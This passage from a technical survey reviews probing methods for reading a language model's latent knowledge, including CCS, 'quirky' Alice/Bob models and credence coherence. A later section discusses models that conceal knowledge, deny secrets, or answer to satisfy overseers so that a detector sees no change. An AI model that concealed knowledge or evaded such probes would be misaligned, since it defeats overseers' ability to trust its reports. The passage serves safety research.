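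Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. Even so, their probe shows how labelled examples can fail to reveal that a probe is tracking something other than the model's knowledge. It was trained on correctly labelled general facts and on examples designed to separate facts from behaviour, and it would have passed a test on similar examples during the conversation. It failed only on claims related to the role. Some of these, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, have no agreed answer, but the probe also failed on the questions about chakras, which do.

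The two experiments used different models, questions and ways of setting up a role, so it is hard to tell why one found stable scores and the other found reversals. The reason may be that a historical character is plainly someone else, whereas in the replayed conversations the model appeared to speak for itself. Explicit fiction had a weak effect, which fits this explanation.

### Ways to tell them apart

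One proposed test uses questions on which experts and the public disagree. If a candidate probe sides with the experts on 44 such questions, it isn't following public opinion, but it may still be following expert opinion. Because experts supply the labels, the test can't show that a probe goes beyond what they believe. It can still help replace a poor human simulator with a better one, which is useful in practice.

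Facts that people discover after a model is trained could show whether a probe has found the model's own knowledge or beliefs it simulates. A simulation of experts from the time of training would give their best guesses, so a probe that clearly beat those guesses would have found something else. The test requires a model that had already worked out what people had not, so failure could mean that the model didn't know either. The statements about Darwin's era are an easier test, because people today know which of his beliefs were wrong, but they can rule out only a simulated Victorian and not a simulated judge from 2026. Later discoveries also could not rule out a simulated agent that predicts them as well as the model does.

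A network may also store its own knowledge differently from knowledge it attributes to others. Farquhar and colleagues find this moderately plausible, and evidence of it is one of the few things that would make them much more optimistic about unsupervised methods. They looked for a property that distinguishes an agent's own knowledge but did not find one. The story experiments suggest two candidates, since the true state of the story could be read from more of the network than a character's belief could, and was more stable across prompts.

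Neither is reliable yet. The "true state" in those experiments is what the story establishes, such as the milk in an imaginary pitcher. A well-informed reader would believe it, but the network may represent facts about the world differently. Stability also has to hold on the questions at issue. Gemma's factual direction was stable on general science but reversed on the disputed topic. Showing that a feature affects behaviour would not prove that it encodes the model's own knowledge, because Mistral's answers also changed when Zhu and colleagues altered its representation of someone else's belief.

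### Does a base model have beliefs of its own?

All these methods assume that the model has beliefs of its own, distinct from the ones it simulates. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and that carrying information about the world is not enough. *Language Models as Agent Models* argues that a model trained only to predict text starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and that the context determines whose beliefs shape the continuation. On that view, a base model might represent many authors' beliefs but have none of its own.

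A model's behaviour can show that it is useful to attribute beliefs without showing what they should be attributed to. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. But when Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while and then questioned several continuations of the same reasoning, the inferred beliefs had changed along the way. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute beliefs to one running instance instead of to the base model, and they leave open whether it might be better to attribute them to a persona.

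If a base model has no beliefs of its own, Burns's list cannot include them, but it could still include a simulated agent that is right more often than any person. Someone who wants only accurate answers could settle for that agent, but would still have to identify it. Known answers may not be enough to do so, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, simulated agents may agree on every question whose answer is known and still disagree about important predictions.

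## Misleading outputs, and the effect of layer, size and training

A probe is most useful if it stays accurate when the model's output is wrong, whatever beliefs the probe detects. Burns and colleagues tried to test this in 2022 by misleading their models.

### The misleading prefix

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" put a block of questions with absurd answers in front of every prompt. The answers placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon, for example, and gave life expectancy in the United States as ten years. A model trained to continue text might carry on in the same style and answer the real question wrongly, even if its activations held the right answer.

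UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The table shows the percentage-point change for all six models.

| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | +1.3 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| DeBERTa | −0.8 | −3.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-J | +3.2 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| T5 | −2.8 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| UnifiedQA | −9.5 | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| T0 | −2.3 | −2.6 | −0.2 |

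The prefix clearly misled only UnifiedQA, so the results on the other five models can't show that CCS withstands misleading outputs. On four of the six models, zero-shot accuracy held up better than CCS accuracy, although most of the differences are small.

It is also doubtful that UnifiedQA was copying falsehoods. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy just by making the prompt unusual. On film reviews, it made "positive" and "negative" less likely as the next word, and many of the most likely words were now numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence of imitation. But outputting a number is a failure to do the task, which is different from giving a wrong answer. The zero-shot method then has to compare two words that both have a low probability.

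The test was also easier for CCS because every text had the same prefix. Normalization and the comparison between the two halves of each pair therefore cancel most of the prefix's direct effect. A prefix that varied from question to question would have been harder to filter out, as the experiments with "Banana" and "Shed" showed.

The supervised ceiling on UnifiedQA stayed at about 90%, which shows that the activations still contained the right answers. CCS's 83.8% accuracy came from the encoder, which reads the question together with the proposed answer. In the decoder, which produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in zero-shot accuracy. Burns and colleagues infer that activations further from the output are less tied to it.

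The researchers also tested CCS with "positive" or "negative" placed before an Amazon review, where DeBERTa's output at the last token had little reason to be informative. Answers derived from that output were 71.6% accurate, compared with 93.7% for CCS, so the probe was not just copying the output. But the gap doesn't show that the model gave misleading answers, because the researchers had deliberately chosen an output that carries little information about sentiment.

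### Models that err on cue

A better test needs a model that has the right answer but reliably outputs a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023, later revised) by fine-tuning language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contains "Bob".

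In the addition dataset, for example, the model has to judge whether a sum is right. It should accept 22 + 59 = 81 when given Alice's name and 22 + 59 = 91 when given Bob's, because Bob adds one to the first digit of every result. The other 11 datasets have similar rules. Bob thinks that a region's capital is always its largest city, and he calls a product review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. These rules make the test harder than reversing every answer would, since anyone who knew about a reversal could undo it.

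Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset, producing 96 "quirky" models. To disturb what the base models had learned as little as possible, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model will output, so the labels don't determine which of the two a probe learns to predict. Testing on Bob's prompts can show which it learned, because there the two can differ. The labels in the diamond thought experiment are ambiguous in the same way, since they fit both the direct translator and the human simulator.

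In the most demanding version, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Harder questions involved, for instance, larger numbers in arithmetic and smaller cities in geography. This imitates a situation where people can check only easy answers and the model is truthful only on questions people can check.

### How much the probes recovered

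Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap in AUROC that a probe closes:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained with true labels on Alice's prompts, and the floor from a probe trained on Bob's answers to his own prompts. On hard questions, the floor had an average AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover half the gap.

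The study compared five supervised methods with CCS and the PCA method. Logistic regression is the ordinary supervised probe. The difference-in-means method uses the direction from the average activation of false examples to that of true ones, and linear discriminant analysis also accounts for how the activations spread within each group. The table gives the average share recovered on Bob's prompts.

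| Method | Trained on all of Alice's questions (%) | Trained on her easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81 | 68 |
| Difference in means | 76 | 69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73 | 60 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89 | 75 |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85 | 72 |
| CCS | 66 | 54 |
| PCA method | 66 | 54 |

Every method recovered more than half the gap on average. On Bob's hard questions, the best supervised probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, and CCS and the PCA method reached about 0.71. Compared with the misleading prefix, this is much better evidence that a probe can give the right answer while the model outputs a wrong one. The supervised probes on contrast pairs used the same pairs as the unsupervised ones, so the difference of about 20 points between the best of these supervised probes and CCS is due to labels.

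The averages cover a wide range, with CCS recovering 93% of the gap on product reviews but only 28% on science questions. On the datasets about capitals and authors, fine-tuning hardly taught the models Bob's mistakes, so the floor and ceiling are nearly equal and the share of the gap recovered means little. The researchers averaged the AUROC values across datasets before calculating the overall shares, which limits the influence of these two datasets.

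CCS and the PCA method had so far been trained only on the prompts that a supervised probe would use. Since they need no labels, a researcher would normally train them on all the prompts, including the hard questions and those where the model errs. When Mallen and colleagues did this, the share recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for the PCA method, even though they had used Alice's correct labels to set the sign. They conclude that these methods don't benefit directly from being unsupervised.

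The name is a likely cause. Both halves of a pair contain the same name, just as both contained "Banana" or "Shed" in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. When the training set includes both names, a probe can learn the combination of name and answer word, or whether the attached answer matches what the model would output. With Alice's prompts alone, the name never varies. But training on the full set also added hard questions, on which the signal for truth may be weaker. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

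Varying the wording caused a similar drop. On Mistral, with easy training questions and a single template, CCS recovered 67% of the gap and the PCA method 59%. When each example used one of at least ten templates at random, CCS fell to −1% and the PCA method to 6%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs only fell from 87% to 83%. CCS recovered to 52% and the PCA method to 64% when the varied texts were placed inside a fixed frame that ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. With this frame, the PCA method did slightly better, reaching 67%, when trained on everything. So unlabelled data from hard questions and untruthful prompts isn't always harmful, at least in this one model, if the text right before the answer stays the same.

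One advantage of the unsupervised probes was that when a CCS or PCA probe worked well on Alice's easy questions, it usually also worked well on Bob's hard ones and rarely switched to predicting the model's output. Supervised probes were less predictable, and some that scored well on Alice's questions reproduced Bob's mistakes on his. Someone with labels for easy questions could therefore use them to judge whether a CCS probe is likely to work on hard ones, although scores on the easy questions were often low.

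### What the middle layers hold

The supervised probes that followed Bob's mistakes came mostly from the later layers. Early layers contained little information about the answer, and probes on middle layers usually predicted the correct answer whichever name appeared.

One possible explanation is that a probe on a middle layer cannot learn the model's eventual output because the network has not computed it yet. Each layer adds to the activation it receives and passes the result on. The network has to work out an answer before it can output one, and to play Bob it may combine the correct answer, his mistaken one and the name only in the late layers.

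Later layers still represent the correct answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with true labels on Bob's prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 even in the last layer, compared with 0.867 on Alice's prompts. The last layer thus represents both the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give. A probe trained on Alice's prompts, where the two coincide, may follow either. The middle layers help because they contain fewer wrong features that a probe could follow, even though later layers also represent the truth.

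Before the experiments, the researchers considered three ways a model might handle the two characters. It might represent a character's knowledge only when that character appears in the prompt, in which case nobody could read the truth from Bob's prompts. It might always represent both characters' answers. Or it might represent only the truth, or the view of some typical person, and adjust it at the end to suit the character. The results count against the first possibility. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers on his prompts also failed to follow the model's output on Alice's prompts, which suggests that the network represents Bob's answers even when he is absent. For some datasets this is unsurprising, since a network would probably detect positive words in a review anyway.

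Two characters are also easy for a model to track. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that in most contexts a base model represents what the actress Jennifer Aniston knows, and they suggest varying the number of characters to find how many a model can track.

The researchers also tested whether the probe directions affect the model's output. They mirrored activations across the plane perpendicular to a probe's direction, so that an activation three units to the "true" side of the average ended up three units to the "false" side. Mirroring along the difference-in-means direction changed the model's answers far more than mirroring along the directions from logistic regression or discriminant analysis. But the effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where the difference-in-means probes generalized best. The probes there clearly detect information about the truth, but there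 is weaker evidence that the model uses those directions to produce its answer. The researchers suggest that errors from the altered activations may build up over the remaining layers and hide the effect.

### Flagging an answer instead of correcting it

If the layers disagree when the model errs, the disagreement could serve as a warning. Mallen and colleagues built a detector that learns what is normal from Alice's easy questions, with no examples from Bob. For each prompt, it collects the probe outputs from all layers into one list and measures how far this list lies from the average for Alice's easy questions, adjusting for how much each output usually varies and which outputs usually rise and fall together.

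Suppose the probes on a middle layer and the last layer normally agree. If the middle-layer probe strongly indicates "true" for a prompt and the last-layer probe indicates "false", the prompt would get a high anomaly score, even if each probe's output was within its usual range.

The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Detectors built on CCS and PCA probes were nearly as good, at 0.90 and 0.91, although these probes were much worse at giving the correct answer. A probe doesn't have to be accurate for this purpose, as long as its outputs change in an unusual way when the model errs.

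The detectors seem to respond largely to the change in the models' behaviour, not just to the name "Bob". If they had noticed only the name, they should have worked equally well on every dataset. They were nearly perfect on most arithmetic datasets, but ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 on capitals and from 0.72 to 0.88 on authors, where the models had barely learned to err. The scores on those two datasets are still well above 0.5, and the name may account for some of that.

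A detector of this kind flags an answer as suspect but does not supply the correct answer. It also needs a threshold, which is hard to choose if the only trusted examples are easy, because a truthful answer to a hard question may also look unusual.

### Choosing a layer

The advice to use a middle layer still leaves many candidates. Mallen and colleagues compared each layer's probe by its AUROC on ordinary validation questions. They chose the earliest layer whose margin above 0.5 was at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer reaches 0.90, they take the first layer with at least 0.88. The rule avoids the late layers without using any of Bob's answers, but it needs labels for the validation questions.

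Burns and colleagues took their main results from the last layer for simplicity. When they ran CCS on every second layer of the six models, the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA did better than the last ones, so the published accuracies probably understate what CCS could do on these two models. But the best layer can differ even between tests of the same model. On a set of reading questions, Fry and colleagues found that CCS did much better on UnifiedQA's decoder than on its encoder, whereas the test with the misleading prefix had suggested the opposite.

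Farquhar and colleagues used layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, but their results did not depend much on this choice. With ordinary prompts, several layers gave similar accuracy. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the correct answer in every layer tested.

This seems to conflict with the quirky models, where middle-layer probes ignored the misleading character. The training data can explain the difference. Farquhar and colleagues trained their probes on texts in which Alice's stated opinion varied, so the probes could learn her opinion. The successful CCS probes on quirky models had trained on prompts with only one name, and when the names varied, those probes also became much worse. Using a middle layer reduces the influence of what the model is about to output, but a probe there can still learn other salient features that vary in the training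 texts.

Using a supervised probe, Lampinen and colleagues could reliably separate factual from non-factual answers in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 only from about layers 24 to 26 onwards. The reversals they had found during conversations about consciousness and chakras were about equally strong in all these layers, so a better choice of layer would not have prevented them. These results show where the information is available to a linear method. This limits what an unsupervised linear probe could find in each layer, but doesn't show that it would find it.

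*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* compared supervised and unsupervised probes layer by layer. The accuracy of unsupervised probes jumped at a certain layer, which came earlier in the larger models of each family. Supervised probes showed no such jump, so the information was probably present well before it became the largest difference within the contrast pairs. The paper recommends the last layer as a convenient choice. However, its task was to judge which of two chatbot answers is better, and nothing in the prompts pushed the models towards a wrong judgement, so the advice may not apply to models whose outputs differ from what their activations indicate.

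*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) ran CCS with the original settings as a baseline for a different method. CCS scored 67% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, where the task is to choose the better of two responses. These figures are for the best layer and the better of the two signs, which could be identified only with labels. Accuracy varied strongly between layers, so choosing a layer without labels would probably have lowered the scores. Even with labels used in this way, the Alpaca result is little better than guessing.

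A low CCS loss doesn't reliably identify the best layer, because the loss can be low even when accuracy is near 50%. In practice, choosing a layer therefore requires some labelled questions, and the chosen layer must also work well on the questions of interest.

An early exit is a simpler way to use a middle layer. It skips the remaining layers and feeds the middle layer's activation directly into the network's final output step, which turns it into probabilities for the next word. If the resulting answers are as accurate as those from CCS, the advantage comes from the layer and not the probe. Comparing CCS only with the model's final output can't show which of the two is responsible. Bashkansky and colleagues added early exits to the original CCS experiments as a baseline to establish where CCS is useful.

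### Architecture and size

CCS performed poorly on early autoregressive models, which suggested that it might not suit models of this type. RoBERTa, DeBERTa and the encoders of T5 and UnifiedQA can use the words on both sides of each token, while GPT-J and GPT-Neo can use only the words before it. GPT-J is trained only to predict the next token, and predicting what follows an answer word at the end of a text may not require checking whether the answer is correct.

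GPT-J also had the lowest supervised ceiling and the lowest zero-shot accuracy of the six models. So CCS did poorly on GPT-J partly because the activations contained less information for it to find, and only the gap between CCS and the supervised ceiling is a failure of the unsupervised method.

Attempts in 2023 to fix the method include VINC, from EleutherAI, and the replication by Bashkansky and colleagues, who also studied the effect of putting worked examples in the prompt.

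Later experiments show that processing text from left to right doesn't in itself prevent CCS from working. Ordinary CCS did well with two autoregressive models, on product reviews with Llama 2 in Schouten and Bloem's tests and on unmodified film reviews with Chinchilla. These tasks are easy, however, and the 63% on TruthfulQA shows that harder questions remain a problem.

Unsupervised probes seem to work better on larger models, up to a point. Among the quirky models, probes recovered a larger share of the gap when the base model was more capable, averaged over all methods. The earlier jump in accuracy in larger Gemma and Llama models also suggests this. But a larger model may also represent other things more strongly. Chinchilla, by far the largest model that Farquhar and colleagues tested, was the only one in which CCS probes followed Alice's unstated bias. An unsupervised probe benefits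 from size only if truth becomes more prominent relative to the other features the probe could find, and average accuracy on ordinary datasets doesn't measure that.

### Training stage

UnifiedQA and T0 are versions of T5 trained further on question answering and other tasks, so the three models allow a rough comparison of training stages. CCS was more accurate on UnifiedQA and T0 than on T5, but it came closer to the supervised ceiling only on UnifiedQA, where it was 8 points below, compared with 13 on both T5 and T0.

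Training a model to do a task well can make the answer easier to find in its activations, but it also makes probing less necessary because the model's output becomes more accurate. T0, which had been trained on most of the test datasets, gave zero-shot answers as accurate as those of the supervised linear probe, so the probe offered no gain in accuracy over the output.

Instruction tuning may also have helped FLAN-T5. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, its probes were harder to distract than T5's. But when the researchers plotted FLAN-T5's activations in the experiment with Alice's bias, the texts also separated by whether they were about companies. They thought it was partly luck that the correct answer was the largest contrast there.

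The fine-tuning method also matters, at least for some probes. Mallen and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in the quirky models. The share recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 68% to 57% for the difference-in-means method but rose from 53% to 58% for CCS. Averaged over all probing methods, the difference was three points.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators in the experiments on question answering and programming. A probe independent of the output would be most valuable for this kind of training. A direct test would run the same unsupervised probes on a base model and the chat model trained from it, using questions where the chat model's answers had become more persuasive but not more accurate.

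### Erring on cue is not concealment

A quirky model gives wrong answers because its training rewarded them whenever Bob's name appeared. The training didn't reward it for hiding the right answer, and it had no goal that a right answer would have hindered. By contrast, a model that conceals information would use it for its own goals while keeping it out of its output. Training a model against a detector might also inadvertently teach it to represent the truth in a way that the detector misses.

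Mallen and colleagues describe a related case that their experiments don't cover. Their models answer truthfully on questions that people can check and switch to another way of answering when Bob appears. A deceptive model might instead answer every question by predicting what will satisfy its overseers, which would differ from the truth only where nobody can check. The anomaly detector would then have no change in behaviour to detect, and every label available for training would fit the feature for what satisfies overseers as well as it fits the feature for truth.

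*Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* studies something closer to concealment. The researchers fine-tuned models to know something specific, such as a secret word, and to use it in later tasks while denying that they knew it. When a model used its secret to answer a question, methods that examine its internals could recover the secret for a fairly large fraction of the prompts. This result may not hold when a prompt asks for the secret directly, because a model can refuse without recalling it.

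These tests look for a particular piece of information rather than a direction that separates true statements from false ones, so they don't show whether CCS or the PCA method would expose a model's denial. Both methods have had some success on induced errors, mainly when the researchers trained them on prompts where the model was truthful. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that lies, and Mallen and colleagues did not test it on one that had learned to hide its answers. The refusals suggest a difficulty for such a test, because if a model can deny knowing a word without first retrieving it, the activations during the denial may contain nothing for a probe to detect.

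## Whether a probe's numbers are degrees of belief

A CCS probe's answer depends only on which of two outputs is higher, so its accuracy is little evidence of what the outputs themselves mean. Burns and colleagues present them as probabilities that a text is true, because the sigmoid puts them between 0 and 1. If the outputs were the model's credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, a developer could use them to tell a firm belief from a hunch. If they are only scores, an output of 0.7 ranks a text above one with an output of 0.6 but doesn't show how strongly the model believes either.

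### Rules that credences follow

Credences in related statements constrain one another. A researcher can test the following rules without knowing which statements are true.

| Relation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Disjunction | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) |
| Entailment | If A guarantees B, P(A) is at most P(B) |
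| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) |

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Somebody with these credences would consider $0.70 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and $0.60 a fair price for one that pays $1 if it is false. Buying both costs $1.30, and exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses $0.30 whether or not the claim is true.

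Another argument for coherence concerns accuracy. The Brier score measures the squared distance of a credence from 1 if the statement is true and from 0 if it is false. If someone has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, the two errors add up to 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would lower these totals to 0.405 and 0.605. The person could therefore become more accurate, whether or not the claim is true, without learning anything.

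Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't collect a payout, but they have other reasons to want coherence. A method that measures belief should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Otherwise, it is hard to say what the model believes about the cup. They ask only for approximate coherence, since people aren't perfectly coherent either.

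Averaging the two estimates in CCS hides violations of the negation rule. If the probe outputs 0.7 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no", the averaged values are ½(0.7 + 0.4) = 0.55 for "yes" and 0.45 for "no". Averaged values always add up to one, so a test of the rule has to use the outputs from before the averaging.

### An objective that penalizes doubt

Suppose a model's evidence favours "yes" with a probability of 70%. A probe that reports this honestly outputs 0.7 for the "yes" text and 0.3 for the "no" text. Its CCS loss is:

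consistency loss = [0.7 − (1 − 0.3)]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(0.7, 0.3)]² = 0.09

A probe has zero loss whether it outputs 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Certainty in either answer, even the less likely one, therefore gives a lower loss than probabilities that express doubt accurately.

Forecasters get the lowest expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of "yes" is 70%, reporting x gives an expected score of 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x², which is 0.21 for x = 0.7 and 0.30 for x = 1. CCS could not simply replace its loss with the Brier score, because computing the score requires the correct answers, which CCS doesn't have.

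A CCS probe's confidence depends on the size of its weights. Doubling θ and b turns 0.7 and 0.3 into about 0.84 and 0.16, and multiplying them by five gives about 0.99 and 0.01, without changing any answer. Larger weights raise the loss only on pairs with both outputs on the same side of 0.5, because they push both towards 0 or both towards 1. The probe's confidence therefore reflects how reliably the two halves of a pair oppose each other and how long training ran, and need not match the strength of the model's evidence.

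The two UnifiedQA probes that Fry and colleagues trained on reading questions show that a probe's confidence may not match its accuracy. The encoder probe gave confident outputs but was right only about half the time, while the decoder probe was almost always right even though its outputs clustered around 0.5. If all the encoder probe's outputs were 0 or 1, its average Brier score per text would be about 0.48. If all the decoder probe's outputs were 0.48 or 0.52, its score would be about 0.23. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25, so as degrees of belief, the outputs of the nearly perfect decoder probe would be barely better than a constant 0.5. Fry and colleagues suggest no longer interpreting CCS outputs as probabilities.

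Their alternative objective doesn't involve probabilities at all. It fixes the length of the weight vector at one, leaves out the sigmoid, and minimizes

(λ − 1)·D + λ·M

where D is the mean squared difference between the scores of a pair's two halves and M is the mean square of their sum. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between making the halves differ and keeping them on opposite sides of zero. Averaged over five datasets and four sets of activations, this objective reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for the PCA method.

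Fry and colleagues used labels to choose λ, which probably explains some of the gain. The PCA method, which doesn't require choosing λ, achieved nearly half the gain. The gain was ten points on DeBERTa but slightly negative on UnifiedQA's decoder. Still, a method can find correct answers at least as well as CCS without producing anything that looks like a probability, so CCS's accuracy is not evidence that its outputs are credences.

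### Calibration and coherence with labels

Forecasters call a set of probabilities calibrated if about 70% of the statements rated 0.7 are true, and likewise for other values. Supervised probes can do well on this measure. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model's answer was correct. For Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers was 1.5 percentage points for the probe and 17.8 for the model's stated confidence. On another set of questions, the gaps were 7.8 and 43.6 points. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) also found that confidence read from a forecasting model's activations was better calibrated than the probabilities the model stated.

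These results show that activations can carry graded information about how likely an answer is to be right. But the probes learned from labels which score corresponds to which probability. Calibrating a CCS probe this way would require the labels that the method is meant to avoid.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested whether calibrated supervised probes were coherent on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The probes divide probability among "true", "false" and "neither". For pairs of statements x and P, the paper compared the probe's outputs for each statement with its output for "Given x, P". At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent in any combination of model and subject. Most were close to coherent, though. The typical adjustment needed to make the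 probabilities coherent was 0.015 for statements about the locations of cities, 0.052 for medical statements and 0.062 for word definitions.

This near-coherence may come from the labels used to train the probe for conditionals. They follow the same logic as the coherence test, so any probe that reproduces them accurately will be roughly coherent. The test also differs from the ordinary rule for conditionals, under which evidence often raises a credence. In the test's three-valued logic, the probability that "Given x, P" is true can't exceed the probability that P is true. Dies and colleagues describe the outputs as estimates of the model's support for a statement rather than direct observations of a unique credence.

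They also used the conditionals to measure how stable a belief is, meaning how often it survives when probed together with other statements the model doesn't reject. They matched beliefs with similar probabilities and then challenged the model on each one in conversation. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in that direction in only 11. This is modest evidence that relations between a probe's outputs predict behaviour that the individual outputs don't.

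Other tests of logical consistency check only the order of the outputs. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained supervised probes on simple affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes beat chance on all six topics with the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but on none with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Probes trained on simple statements also generalized to statements joined by "and" or "or" in a smaller Llama 3.1 model. But a probe that gives 0.8 to "Paris is in France" and 0.9 to "Paris is in France and Oslo is in Norway" can have a perfect AUROC even though it violates the conjunction rule.

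### Premises in the text

A credence should change in response to relevant evidence but not irrelevant text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested probes for this by placing premises before a hypothesis. One hypothesis was that the shortest day in New York falls in June. The premises, which together contradict it, were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in that hemisphere's winter.

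The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on school science questions. Contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), a variant of CCS, looks for a plane across which the two halves of a pair are mirror images. The researchers say it behaves similarly to CCS but trains more stably. The last column gives the effect of an unrelated premise as a multiple of the relevant premise's effect, so it should be zero.

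| Probe and training texts | Supporting premise | No premise | Contradicting premise | Effect of unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCR, without premises | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| CCR, with premises | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Supervised, without premises | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Supervised, with premises | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

Every probe's output moved in the right direction on average, but unrelated premises also moved it a lot. Even premises made of random characters had about half the effect of relevant ones on the two probes trained with premises. The ratio for the first CCR probe is high partly because relevant premises hardly affected it. The supervised probes also responded to irrelevant text, so the lack of labels can't be the only cause of this sensitivity.

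It is less clear how a credence should respond when the text calls a premise "incorrect". A model that relies on the text should treat the premise as false, while one that relies on what it learned in training should ignore the label. The rules of probability allow either response, and the right one depends on how reliable the text is. In the later layers, an instruction-tuned version of OLMo relied more on the text than the base model did.

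Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of affirmed premises along the probe's direction towards "false" in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. This lowered the probe's output for hypotheses that followed from the premises, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised it for hypotheses that contradicted them. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the network draws conclusions. But they measured the effect with a probe along the same direction, so the result doesn't show that the model's answers changed.

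Longer texts can disrupt a probe more severely. Lampinen and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3, and a scripted conversation about chakras reversed the probes' outputs even though it contained no good evidence for the power of chakras.

### Four standards applied to CCS

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. They discuss CCS only under coherence, but the evidence is enough to judge it on all four.

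The representation should be accurate on questions where we can expect the model to have true beliefs, because those beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. CCS is accurate on easy tasks such as product reviews. On other tasks its accuracy is often well below the supervised ceiling, which suggests that it misses answers present in the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein require credences to be accurate under a scoring rule such as the Brier score, and the two UnifiedQA probes suggest that CCS can score poorly on that measure even when its answers are right.

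Coherence is one standard for degrees of belief. CCS trains a probe so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to one, but on new questions they often don't. Coherence also covers rewordings and compound statements. CCS is less sensitive to wording than the model's own answers, and its probes generalize better to "and" statements than to "or" statements. But accuracy on compound statements doesn't show that the outputs obey the rules of probability, and many features other than truth are also coherent.

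**Uniformity** requires that the same way of reading the representation work for every subject. If the direction of truth flips between subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as a different way of reading it. By this standard, the transfer results for CCS are weak evidence of uniformity, because Burns and colleagues probably chose the sign separately for each dataset.

Normalizing each dataset separately also makes a probe's output for one question depend on the other questions in the set. In the toy model of normalization, when a question's correct answer is "yes", a probe with a weight of 1 along the truth direction gives the "yes" text 0.73 if half the answers in the set are "yes", but 0.55 if 90% are. The model's activation is the same in both cases, and a degree of belief about one question shouldn't depend on which other questions a researcher happened to collect.

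If a representation encodes a belief, the model should use it as one. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that belief. If the shift only flipped its answer to a question about umbrellas, the evidence would be weaker, since the shift might affect only how the model labels statements. They add that such tests are hard to interpret without knowing what the model is trying to do, because an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same belief differently. The CCR experiment suggests that later judgements draw on a similar direction, but CCS has not passed a test as demanding as the umbrella test.

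### What incoherence and coherence can show

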